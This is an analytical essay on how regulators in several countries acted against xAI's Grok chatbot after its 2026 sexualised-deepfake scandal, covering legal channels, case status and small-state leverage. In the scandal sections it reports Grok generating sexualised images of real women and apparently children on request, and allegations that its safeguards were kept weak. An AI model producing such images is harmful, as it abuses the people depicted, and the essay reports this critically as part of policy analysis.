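# How enforcement against one AI product spreads from country to country

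## What counts as enforcement and how it can cross a border

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia's communications ministry cut off access to Grok, the AI chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to stop people from using it to make pornographic fakes of real women and children. Two days later Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X, the social media platform where Grok posts its answers. By 15 January X had barred the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis and other revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the restriction applied to all users.

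The dates of those five days can't establish that Jakarta's action prompted London's, or that the two together led X to act, because all three may have been reacting to the same newspaper stories. The question is whether, when several countries act against one AI product, one action brings about the next, and who has the power to change the product for everybody.

An enforcement action is any step in which a regulator, prosecutor, ministry or court uses legal power against a product or its maker. Fines count, and so do letters demanding information. An action propagates when it makes another action, or a change in the product, more likely in a different jurisdiction.

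### Who can act

Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, which can apply to image generators. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses. The Commissioner reasoned that a fake picture of an identifiable person is still that person's personal information, so X and xAI needed consent to make it, which they did not have. In the EU, a company's lead privacy authority is the one in its host state, the country where it has its regional establishment. For X that is Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Grok in February 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI that same month, disclosed the inquiry in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

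Online safety regulators check whether a platform assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content. Ofcom does this in Britain, the eSafety Commissioner in Australia, and the European Commission for the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

Consumer authorities focus on what a company told its customers. In the United States, state attorneys general do much of this work. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about the safety of its AI products.

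Prosecutors can pursue individuals as well as companies. Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include Grok and summoned Musk to be questioned in April. He ignored the summons, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

Some ministries can cut off a service by their own order. Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok and, at the same time, required X to explain the harm Grok was causing (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok over risks*). A civil court can act only after somebody sues. The British MP Jess Asato sued in July 2026, asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, described the case as a test of an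 AI firm's liability for its outputs.

An authority's remit often covers only part of a product. Grok reaches the public in three forms: a chatbot inside X, which X Corp. provides; an account on X that answers when users tag it, which xAI runs; and xAI's separate app and website. Ofcom's January investigation named only X, while the regulator was still assessing whether xAI had a case to answer. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The limits are unclear in the EU too. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the DSA mentions Grok, and she argues that they should have. So two authorities acting against Grok may be pursuing different companies over different parts of the service.

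### What they can do

The measures run roughly from mild to severe.

- An information request puts questions to the company. Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself.
- An order to keep records stops a company from destroying evidence. The European Commission told X to retain everything relating to Grok until the end of the year, and a spokesperson was careful to add that this did not amount to a formal investigation, as Desmarais, in *From bans to probes*, recounted.
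- A formal investigation gathers evidence towards a finding. Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can make a final one.
- An interim order restricts the product before anyone has decided whether the company broke the law. Malaysia's communications regulator called its own restriction on Grok "preventive and proportionate" while proceedings went on.
- A block cuts off access within the state's territory. It may be interim, as in Indonesia and Malaysia, which Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, identified as the first two countries to block Grok.
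- An undertaking is a promise that the company makes to the authority. X and xAI gave the Canadian commissioner something close to one: they accepted four of the office's five recommendations, including an annual independent audit, and refused to suspend Grok's image generator.
- A fine takes money. Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and X has challenged that decision in court.
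- An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. Asato wants one, and so do the plaintiffs in two proposed class actions against xAI in California.

Authorities don't all take these steps in order. Indonesia went almost straight to a block, while British law requires Ofcom to work through its stages and, in the most serious cases, to persuade a court before a service can be blocked. A quick block therefore reflects a country's legal procedures as well as how seriously its government took the problem.

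### How a state reaches a company abroad

xAI and X Corp. both have their registration in the United States, their home state. Canada's claim over them rests on a test that its courts developed: the privacy law covers a foreign organisation if there is a "real and substantial connection" between its activity and Canada.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined how X and xAI are connected to Canada. Both companies sell to Canadians, through subscriptions and, in X's case, advertising. X had about 8.8 million monetizable daily users in Canada, and xAI about 1.3 million. The companies' terms of service and privacy policies apply to people there. Personal information crosses the border whenever a Canadian uses Grok, and the companies can also process pictures of Canadians who have never opened an account. X has a Canadian subsidiary, but the commissioner didn't need it to establish a connection.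 In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, an earlier case about a website run from Romania, the Federal Court had already held that a website can have such a connection without a physical presence in Canada, because telecommunications occur "both here and there".

On this reasoning, almost any country with a fair number of users could claim jurisdiction over almost any popular chatbot. Making the company obey is harder. The Canadian office concluded that it had jurisdiction to investigate and make recommendations, but X and xAI rejected the most burdensome recommendation. Musk stayed away from Paris. Blocking a service avoids some of this difficulty, because internet providers inside the country can do it without the company's cooperation. A block can also pressure a company into cooperating. In 2024, X refused to comply with a Brazilian judge's order, Brazil blocked the whole site, and the company gave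 way, according to The Jerusalem Post's coverage of the SpaceX filing.

### Three channels and a rival explanation

Enforcement can cross a border through a regulator network, a standing body in which national regulators share information, issue joint statements or run joint investigations. Italy's data protection authority said in January that it was working with Ireland's on Grok, the kind of contact these networks make easier. Regulators can use a network to pass on suspicions, evidence or legal theories. A regulator can also decide to hold back after learning through the network that another is already handling the case.

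The second channel is a firm-wide fix, a change that the company makes to the product in every country, whoever asked for it. It requires no contact between governments. If British pressure leads X to change Grok everywhere, people in Peru get the change even if their government has done nothing. The company can instead use a geoblock, a restriction that applies only to users in chosen countries. X's January announcement contained both. For all users, Grok's account stopped editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but X blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

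The third channel is reliance on foreign findings, in which a regulator or court uses what another country's authority found. The strength of this reliance varies a lot. An Australian court, for example, might accept the Canadian finding about X's safeguards as evidence of fact, or it might borrow the Canadian argument about consent and collect its own evidence. Much more rarely, a legal rule might bind it to the foreign result.

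The alternative to all three is a common shock, one event to which many regulators respond separately. Canada shows how hard this is to rule out. Its commissioner opened the case on 15 January, after Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain had all acted, which looks like following. But the published findings attribute the case to press reports from late December and early January and "the growing concern" after them, which may or may not include other regulators' concern. The two explanations differ on whether Canada would have been less likely to act if Indonesia had done nothing. Under a pure common shock, it would not have been. Both explanations can be partly true, since a scandal may make every regulator want to act, and the first one to do so may make the rest act sooner.

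### The case, the outcome and the fix

Different parts of an enforcement action can spread to other countries separately. The opening of a case spreads most easily, since an authority needs only reasonable grounds to start investigating. Outcomes take far longer. Canada published its findings in June 2026, and in early December Vergnolle still described the European Commission's Grok investigation as undecided.

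X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they restricted the Grok account on 8 January and extended the same measures to the other versions of Grok, for all users, on 14 January. No authority had yet made a final finding against them over the images. Authorities continued to act afterwards. Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" but carried on investigating. The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reports that Indonesia was still blocking Grok on 26 January and that its minister was waiting for assurance that the company had complied. Canada opened its case the day after the measures were extended and concluded five months later that X and xAI had not shown their safeguards to be effective.

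### Local leverage, global leverage and what makes a state small

A state has local leverage if it can change what a product does within its borders, and global leverage if it can change what the product does everywhere. Britain claims only local leverage under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom says "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see". The Canadian commissioner's recommendation to suspend the image generator covered "all of X Corp.'s and xAI's products", and its wording did not limit the suspension to Canada, but the companies could refuse it and did. Blocking a product gives a state strong local leverage, but it gives global leverage only if the company wants the market back enough to change the product itself, and would rather do that for everyone than build a separate version for one country.

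How badly a company wants a market back depends largely on money, so a "small state" here means one whose market brings in a minor share of the product's revenue, whatever its population. Indonesia probably counts as small for X, despite its many users. *X Users, Stats, Data & Trends* (DataReportal, 2026), which compiles figures from X's advertising tools, puts the platform's audience there at 20.1 million in October 2026, the fourth largest in the world and ahead of Britain's 15.2 million. The statistics site Business of Apps estimates that the United States had about 14 percent of Twitter's users but accounted for more than half of its revenue, which makes an average American user worth at least six times as much as an average user elsewhere. If Indonesian users were worth the average for everyone outside the United States, Indonesia would bring in under 3 percent of X's revenue. The true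 share is probably lower, since that average includes Japan and Western Europe.

This is a rough estimate from sources of different dates, and SpaceX's accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm it. The company reported $18.7 billion in revenue for 2025, including $13.0 billion from the United States. The only other countries it lists separately are Ireland and Canada, so Indonesia is included in "All Other". These totals also cover rockets and satellite internet; the segment that holds X and Grok brought in $3.2 billion.

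Britain has historically supplied only about 5.3 percent of X's revenue, according to a former head of Twitter's British business interviewed by Fortune (2026). By revenue alone, Britain is closer to Indonesia than to the United States. But a fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue would equal nearly two years of X's British revenue at that rate. A state that can collect a fine on worldwide revenue can therefore threaten a company with losing more than the share of revenue it would give up by leaving.

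Three views of who holds global leverage follow from this. The first is that the authorities of large markets, above all the EU, decide what a company has to change, and small states follow their lead. The second is that a small state that acts early can set off enforcement in other countries or shape it, even though losing that state's market would do the company little harm. The third is that the company and its home government decide whether a foreign demand changes the product for everyone or leads to a geoblock.

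## The Grok image scandal of 2026 and the official responses to it

Musk proposed a chatbot to "combat bias" in 2023, and xAI built Grok. The second version, released in August 2024, could generate pictures. By May 2025, people on X were asking it to undress women in photographs, and it was returning pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. The first official act described here came seven months later.

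### How people used it

The three versions of Grok differ in who sees the picture. When someone tags the Grok account under a photograph and types a request, the account posts the altered picture as a public reply, where the woman in it may see it. The chatbot inside X and the standalone app return the picture only to the person who asked. Wired reported in early January that the app and website were producing far more graphic material than the account, including fake images of celebrities in sexual acts.

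In late December 2025, X added an "Edit image" button, which let users alter a picture by typing an instruction. Within days, requests like "put her in a bikini" had become a craze. Some users asked for sexual poses and others for blood and bruises. Most of the people in the pictures were women and girls.

xAI seems to have had few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, which put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X had considered the danger of child sexual abuse material on its platform in one of its annual risk reports, but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

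In lawsuits filed in November, Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok's makers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to draw users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. The complaints quote safety instructions telling the model to presume good faith and that the words "teenage" and "girl" need not refer to a minor. No court has yet tested the allegations. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated French summary of a Wired report.

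Musk initially treated the craze as a joke. On 2 January he wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 14 January he said he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, adding "Literally zero". His denial covered only nudity, but much of the evidence about children concerned bikinis and transparent clothing. Later on 14 January, the company announced the restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

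### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. From a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children.

The second number, 23,000, is much less certain than the first. If Grok made at least 3 million images, each image in the sample represents 150 or more, so the estimate comes from about 150 sampled images at most. With so few, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about 16 percent in either direction. Errors of judgement could matter more, since a person or software had to decide whether an artificial picture showed someone under 18. A finished picture also doesn't show whether the person in it had agreed to the edit.

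Vergnolle gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but this is an extrapolation, so the true number could be lower. The legal definition of such material also varies by country. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said in January that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the Australian legal threshold, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, a Reuters round-up of official reactions. The regulator may have seen only a few examples, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it does show why the number of illegal images may differ greatly from the number of sexualised ones.

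AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analysed a different set of 20,000 images, made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2 percent, or 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty images, or 0.15 percent of the sample, showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center's figures imply a share of up to 0.77 percent for sexualised images of children. Part of the gap may come from timing, since AI Forensics' sample ends just before the press took up the story. The two groups also classified the images differently.

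AI Forensics separately examined about 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's app and website. Almost a tenth showed very young-looking, photorealistic people in sexual activity. This is the most disturbing of these findings and the hardest to generalise from, because the sample included only files that could be found, which may be very different from a random sample of what users made.

Another analysis, reported by Bloomberg, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. That was 84 times the combined output of the five largest deepfake websites. At that rate, Grok would have needed almost nineteen days to reach 3 million, but X introduced its first restrictions only about two weeks after the edit button arrived. Either the pace, which was changing quickly, was higher on other days, or the two counts used different definitions.

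Grok seems to have been producing thousands of these images an hour at the peak. The total for the whole period is much less certain. Online safety regulators are less concerned with the exact total than with whether X had assessed the risk and taken reasonable steps to reduce it.

### What the authorities did

The first official steps came on 2 January, in Paris and New Delhi. French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal" and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the DSA. Two members of the French parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, also contacted the prosecutors, who added the matter to an existing inquiry into X. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, a Hungarian news report from that day. India's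 IT ministry sent X a formal notice, giving it 72 hours to report on the action it was taking.

The table lists these and the main steps that followed until mid-February. GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

| Date (2026) | Authority | Legal basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers and Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Referral; prosecutors add Grok to an open inquiry into X |
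| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Formal notice over obscene images | Demand to take images down and report within 72 hours |
| 5 January | Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Request for an explanation |
| Early January | European Commission | DSA | Order to keep records on Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 January | Japan's Cabinet Office | AI Promotion Act | Meeting with X's Japanese subsidiary; written questions |
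| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Anti-pornography law | Block, until 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications law | Block, until 23 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act, sections 9–12 and 20–22 | Formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | State law | Investigation of xAI |
| 15 January | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | PIPEDA | Extension of an existing investigation of X to Grok |
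| 16 January | Philippine communications technology department | Anti-Child Pornography Act; Cybercrime Prevention Act | Block, until 21 January |
| January | eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Image-based abuse scheme | Investigation |
| 26 January | European Commission | DSA | Formal proceedings against X |
| By early February | Brazil's government and federal prosecutors | — | 30 days for xAI to stop the fake sexual images |
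| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | Formal investigations of X and xAI |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors, with Europol | Criminal law | Search of X's offices; summons for Musk |
| 16 February | Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Inquiry into X |

Some of these measures are much weaker than they look in a list. Japan's AI Promotion Act, for example, has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate. The Cabinet Office told X that it might issue "administrative guidance", advice the company can ignore. A week after the meeting, the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said that X had still not replied.

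The Philippines blocked Grok for five days, Malaysia for twelve and Indonesia for about three weeks. Each government restored access after the company promised or introduced safeguards.

An early date in the table can also reflect work that began before the scandal. Authorities in Paris and Canada were already investigating X over other matters, so they could extend existing cases while other authorities had to open new ones.

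The list leaves out appeals that used no legal power and police work on individual users. 35 American state attorneys general called on xAI on 23 January to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes, and 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement about such images. The Irish police had 200 investigations into Grok-generated images by 14 January and 244 by early March, about half of which concerned child sexual abuse material.

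### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Canada's is the only investigation in the table known to have ended in published findings, which went against the companies in June. The others have moved at very different speeds.

#### Britain

Ofcom's case is still open but has narrowed since January. It concerns X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in Britain. On 3 February, Ofcom settled an open question about xAI by concluding that the company lay outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case. This is probably because the duties at issue apply to services where users encounter each other's content, which doesn't describe a standalone chatbot well.

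In February and March, Ofcom researchers tested X and the version of Grok on it in a "behavioural audit", using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled.

Ofcom's update of 14 October, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, announced a narrower scope for its investigation into X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's page on the case, gives the reasons. Ofcom had found that some pornography behind X's age gates remained open to users who had not proved they were adults. The fault appeared only under specific conditions and was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it at once. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them, and said it might return to them if new information came up.

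Ofcom is still investigating the issues closest to the scandal, which are whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and whether it did enough to protect people in Britain from it. Ofcom is also still examining how X handles reports and complaints about such content. Nine months in, it had not issued a provisional decision, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

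Ofcom's case page describes a change to X's age gates in the October update, but *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

The October update also covered X's promise to Ofcom in May to review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster. X's first quarterly figures met the agreed targets, but the agreement didn't resolve the Grok case. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms across the industry that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

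The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, is investigating xAI as well as X, so its case, unlike Ofcom's, could lead to action against xAI. As far as is publicly known, it has not reached a decision.

#### The European Union and Ireland

The European Commission has had formal proceedings open since 26 January over whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. By early December it had not published preliminary findings, in which it explains how it thinks a company broke the law.

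Ten months isn't long for a DSA case. On 3 December the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case it had opened in April 2024. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company may then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law only after these steps, and it can then impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. If the Grok case took as long as Meta's, X would receive preliminary findings in the late summer of 2028. The comparison is rough, since the Commission may regard sexual images of children as more urgent than scams.

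Vergnolle, a legal scholar critical of X, regards the case as a test of the whole DSA. She argues that illegality is least in doubt where the material shows child abuse, so a regulator that can't secure consequences there will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. But the Commission may also have to decide whether Grok is part of X's service, because X left Grok out of its risk reports. That question is harder, since the obvious illegality of some images doesn't answer it.

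Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) notified X of a "large-scale inquiry" on 16 February, having been in contact with the company since the first press reports. The inquiry is examining whether X had a lawful ground for using people's personal data to make these images, whether it built privacy protection into the product, and whether it carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before especially risky uses of data. The European Commission is asking a question similar to the last of these, but under a different law. No decision in the Irish inquiry was known by early December.

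The Irish regulator can get results faster by asking. In November it objected to X training AI models on information about other people gathered through Grok Bot, X's AI agent, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. This matter was separate from the image inquiry, as was the investigation into X's age checks and parental controls that Ireland's media regulator opened in September (The Irish Times, *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography*, 2026). Headlines about "Ireland investigating X" may refer to any of the three.

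#### France

The French case has gone furthest in pursuing Musk personally. It began before the scandal as an inquiry into alleged manipulation of X's algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. Prosecutors later widened it to include Holocaust denial, complicity in possessing and spreading child abuse images, and sexual deepfakes. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value.

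After Musk failed to appear in April, the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Under French law, judges give this status to suspects against whom they see serious evidence, before any decision on whether to hold a trial. The judges can summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation. If the suspects don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect, so Musk's absence can delay the case but can't stop it.

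The request was apparently still pending in late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was using a book due out on 2 September to call for a formal investigation of Musk.

#### The United States and the courts

American authorities have turned to lawsuits. Baltimore sued xAI under consumer protection law in March, and Virginia and Oregon later sued SpaceX and X Corp. in their own state courts. The two states also allege that xAI's reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children were often incomplete. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the complaints, the states say the clearinghouse could not act on 90 percent of tens of thousands of reports. If that is right, the harm went beyond the images, because investigators lost leads about real children.

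Private claimants have sued too, among them three teenagers from Tennessee who say a user made abuse images from pictures of them. A court in Amsterdam has issued an order concerning Grok.

### New laws and the EU ban on nudification tools

Some governments responded by changing the law. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the British government said that an offence of creating intimate images without consent would come into force that week, and that it planned to ban nudification apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal law bill to cover AI-made pictures of "nearly nude" people. They voted down a wider proposal to cover humiliating images, such as those of people in transparent bathing suits or covered in blood or bruises. Grok's users had asked for both kinds of image, so the wording determines how much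 of the January material such a law would cover.

The EU amended its AI Act, the general law on AI products, to add a ban that covers AI nudification tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

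Vergnolle doubts that another law was the best response. She thinks the EU already had rules that should have prevented the scandal and needed to enforce them vigorously. The unfinished DSA case partly supports her argument. But the DSA regulates how a large platform manages its risks, while the new ban targets the AI tool, so the ban may be easier to apply to Grok's separate app and website, where the link to X is weakest. The ban is unlikely to help with last winter's images, which users made almost a year before it applied. The Commission and the Irish regulator are pursuing those under the older laws.

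## The view that large regulators decide and small states follow

The best-known case for this view comes from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University. She noticed that when the EU sets a strict rule for its own market, many companies follow it everywhere, because that costs them less than making a separate product for Europe. She called this the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU was then the only jurisdiction able to exert this influence alone across many areas of law, including antitrust, privacy and environmental protection. The EU needs no treaty to do this, and other governments can do little to stop it.

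### Bradford's five conditions

The effect depends on five conditions.

- The market has to be large. Interviewed for Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford pointed to the EU's more than 500 million relatively wealthy consumers (about 450 million now that Britain has left) and said that few companies could afford to stop trading with Europe.
- The state needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
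- The rules have to be stricter than other countries' rules. Otherwise companies that already obey a stricter country have nothing to change.
- The rules have to concern something that can't move away. An investor can shift capital abroad to escape a rule, but a chatbot company can't move its European users to Texas.
- The product has to be costly to divide by country.

Only the last condition extends a regulator's leverage from its own market to the rest of the world. If a regulator meets just the other four, a company may obey it at home and change nothing abroad.

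In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

On this account, a company facing a new EU rule decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell one version of the product or two. The first decision depends on the absolute size of the EU market, and the second depends on its size relative to the rest of the world. So a company might be unable to give up Europe and still find it worthwhile to keep a less restricted version for a bigger market. This could easily be X's position, since more than half of its revenue has historically come from the United States.

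Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for parts of the AI Act, especially for some of the products it classes as high-risk, such as medical devices and systems for managing workers. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The effect should be strongest where compliance requires "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. They expected a much weaker effect from a rule that chatbots must disclose they are machines, because a company can add the notice for Europeans only. They also thought prohibitions would generally not spread this way, because a prohibition removes a product from the EU market instead of requiring a better one.

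The Brussels effect is an awkward explanation for the Grok case. The European Commission is pursuing X under the DSA, and Siegmann and Anderljung suspected, without examining it closely, that much of the DSA would have no strong de facto effect because companies could differentiate by country. By their reasoning, the DSA and the EU's new prohibition on nudification tools, the EU measures aimed most directly at Grok's images, are among the less likely to change the product elsewhere. Whether they do probably depends on how xAI makes the product safe. If the model learns in training to refuse to undress people, a second, looser model would be expensive, but a filter on requests from certain countries is cheap.

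They also noted that the de jure effect is hard to establish, because a government that adopts a rule like the EU's may be copying it or may be responding to the same need. This is the same common shock problem that arises with enforcement actions.

### Why a small state's threat is weak

Michal Gal, a competition lawyer at the University of Haifa, has studied the position of small states in merger and cartel cases. Much of her reasoning also applies to enforcement against AI products.

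*Size Does Matter* (Gal, 2006), a speech given in Barbados, gives the example of a hypothetical merger between the main airlines serving the island. The Barbadian authority might conclude that the merger would hurt passengers. But the island is a tiny part of the airlines' business, so if the authority imposed serious restrictions, they would most likely stop flying there and merge anyway. The authority also has few people to analyse the merger, and the airlines' home governments may favour it.

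Paas-Mohando (2014), in *Extraterritorial Merger Control Enforcement in Small Economies*, states that a foreign company will leave a small state if the revenue it loses there is less than the extra revenue it expects from the merger elsewhere. Its departure may hurt local consumers more than the merger would, and both sides know this. Gal (2008), in *Free Movement of Judgments*, therefore expected companies to leave only rarely. The small state usually backs down first, sometimes without the company having to say that it would leave.

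Israel faced this choice in 2000, when Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its competition authority was worried about the Israeli ice-cream market, but prohibiting the merger might have driven the companies out of the country. It settled for requiring that an independent distributor sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and set its own prices, that quality and quantity not fall, and that the distributor get any new products. Israel had some local leverage and used it to get these conditions, but the merger went ahead.

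Gal (2012), in *Merger Policy for Small and Micro Jurisdictions*, defines a small economy as one that can support only a few competitors in most of its industries, such as Israel, New Zealand or Singapore. This differs from the definition of a small state used here, and Indonesia might well not meet Gal's definition. But the argument about a foreign company leaving depends only on how much of its business is at stake, so it also applies to Indonesia and X.

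Small states also have a good reason to let others go first. An investigation costs about the same in any country, so it is a far greater burden for a small authority. Gal points out that large authorities generally prosecute international cartels, which then tend to stop, whereas a domestic cartel will continue until the local authority acts. A small authority with few investigators sensibly assigns them to the domestic cartel. It may be able to use the larger authority's work later. In *Increasing Deterrence of International Cartels through Reliance on Foreign Decisions*, Gal (2015) describes how Brazil relied on American and European findings when it fined members of a worldwide vitamins cartel.

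But small states can lose out when they leave enforcement to larger ones. The vitamins cartel made an estimated profit of more than $8 billion, and only six jurisdictions prosecuted it. Their penalties came to about 11 percent of the damage it did worldwide. Countries that left enforcement to others benefited when the cartel ended but received no compensation. Gal adds that companies may design a cartel to continue in places that don't prosecute, much like a geoblock. Even a diligent large authority looks mainly at its own market. Paas-Mohando notes that it may also approve a harmful merger to favour a national champion, leaving its smaller neighbours with the consequences.

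I would expect some of this to weaken when applied to a chatbot.

An airline merger is hard to undo in only one country, so Barbados can't object without asking the airlines to change their plans everywhere. But xAI can switch off a feature in Indonesia and leave it on in Brazil. A government may also fear losing Grok less than losing an airline service. Indonesia chose to cut off Grok, which is the outcome Gal's small state is trying to avoid.

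Some practising lawyers think small states are "overly paranoid" about this. In their experience, large companies don't want a reputation for breaking the law anywhere, so they notify both small and large authorities of their mergers. Paas-Mohando has found the same in her practice. But notifying an authority is a small burden, and she suspects companies would behave differently if a small state tried to stop a merger they really wanted.

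Gal proposes that small states act together, so that the company has more to lose. Small EU members can already do this by referring some mergers to the European Commission, which can prohibit the mergers and impose heavy fines.

### A worked example

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for treating companies' compliance as agreement with European values. They argue that Meta changed how it handles data because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and had received more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines. They object to the EU's claim to legitimacy, but their explanation of why companies comply fits the Brussels effect very well, and it suggests treating the company's choice as a comparison of costs.

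A company that receives a demand to fix a feature can make the fix, ignore the demand and risk a penalty, or leave the country and give up its profit there. It makes the fix only if that is the cheapest of these, so the condition is:

cost of the fix < the smaller of (expected penalty, local profit at risk)

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros a year. The fix costs 12, of which 4 is for a filter that disables the feature and 8 is for running the filtered version alongside the original. For simplicity, the feature earns nothing in the states that object to it.

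| Who makes the demand | Cost of the fix | Expected penalty | Local profit at risk | Does the company make the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small state | 12 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Ten small states with the same demand | 12 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| One large state | 12 | 60 | 200 | Yes |
| One large state without penalties | 12 | 0 | 200 | No |

The small state threatens a fine of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of collecting it. The company would rather leave, at a cost of 3, than spend 12. Doubling the fine wouldn't help, because leaving would still cost only 3.

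Ten such states together threaten the company with a loss of 30, and a single filtered version costing 12 satisfies them all if they want the same thing. If each insisted on its own version, the company would have to spend 12 to avoid a loss of 3 in each state, and it would refuse every time. The large state succeeds alone because a one-in-five chance of a 300 fine is an expected loss of 60.

The company can then keep two versions, which costs 8, or apply the filter worldwide and lose whatever the feature earns in the rest of the world. If the feature earns 5 there, filtering everywhere saves 3, so the company does that. If it earns 40, the company pays the 8 and uses a geoblock. A feature can also lose money elsewhere, for example because advertisers object to it. The company would then have reason to withdraw it everywhere even if a second version were free, and might do so without pressure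 from a regulator.

Suppose the company chose the geoblock. Adding another country to the restricted list might now cost only 0.2, so the small state that failed before can get the same fix by asking again. If it wants a stricter filter, which would cost another 4, it will fail again, because the company still has only 3 to lose.

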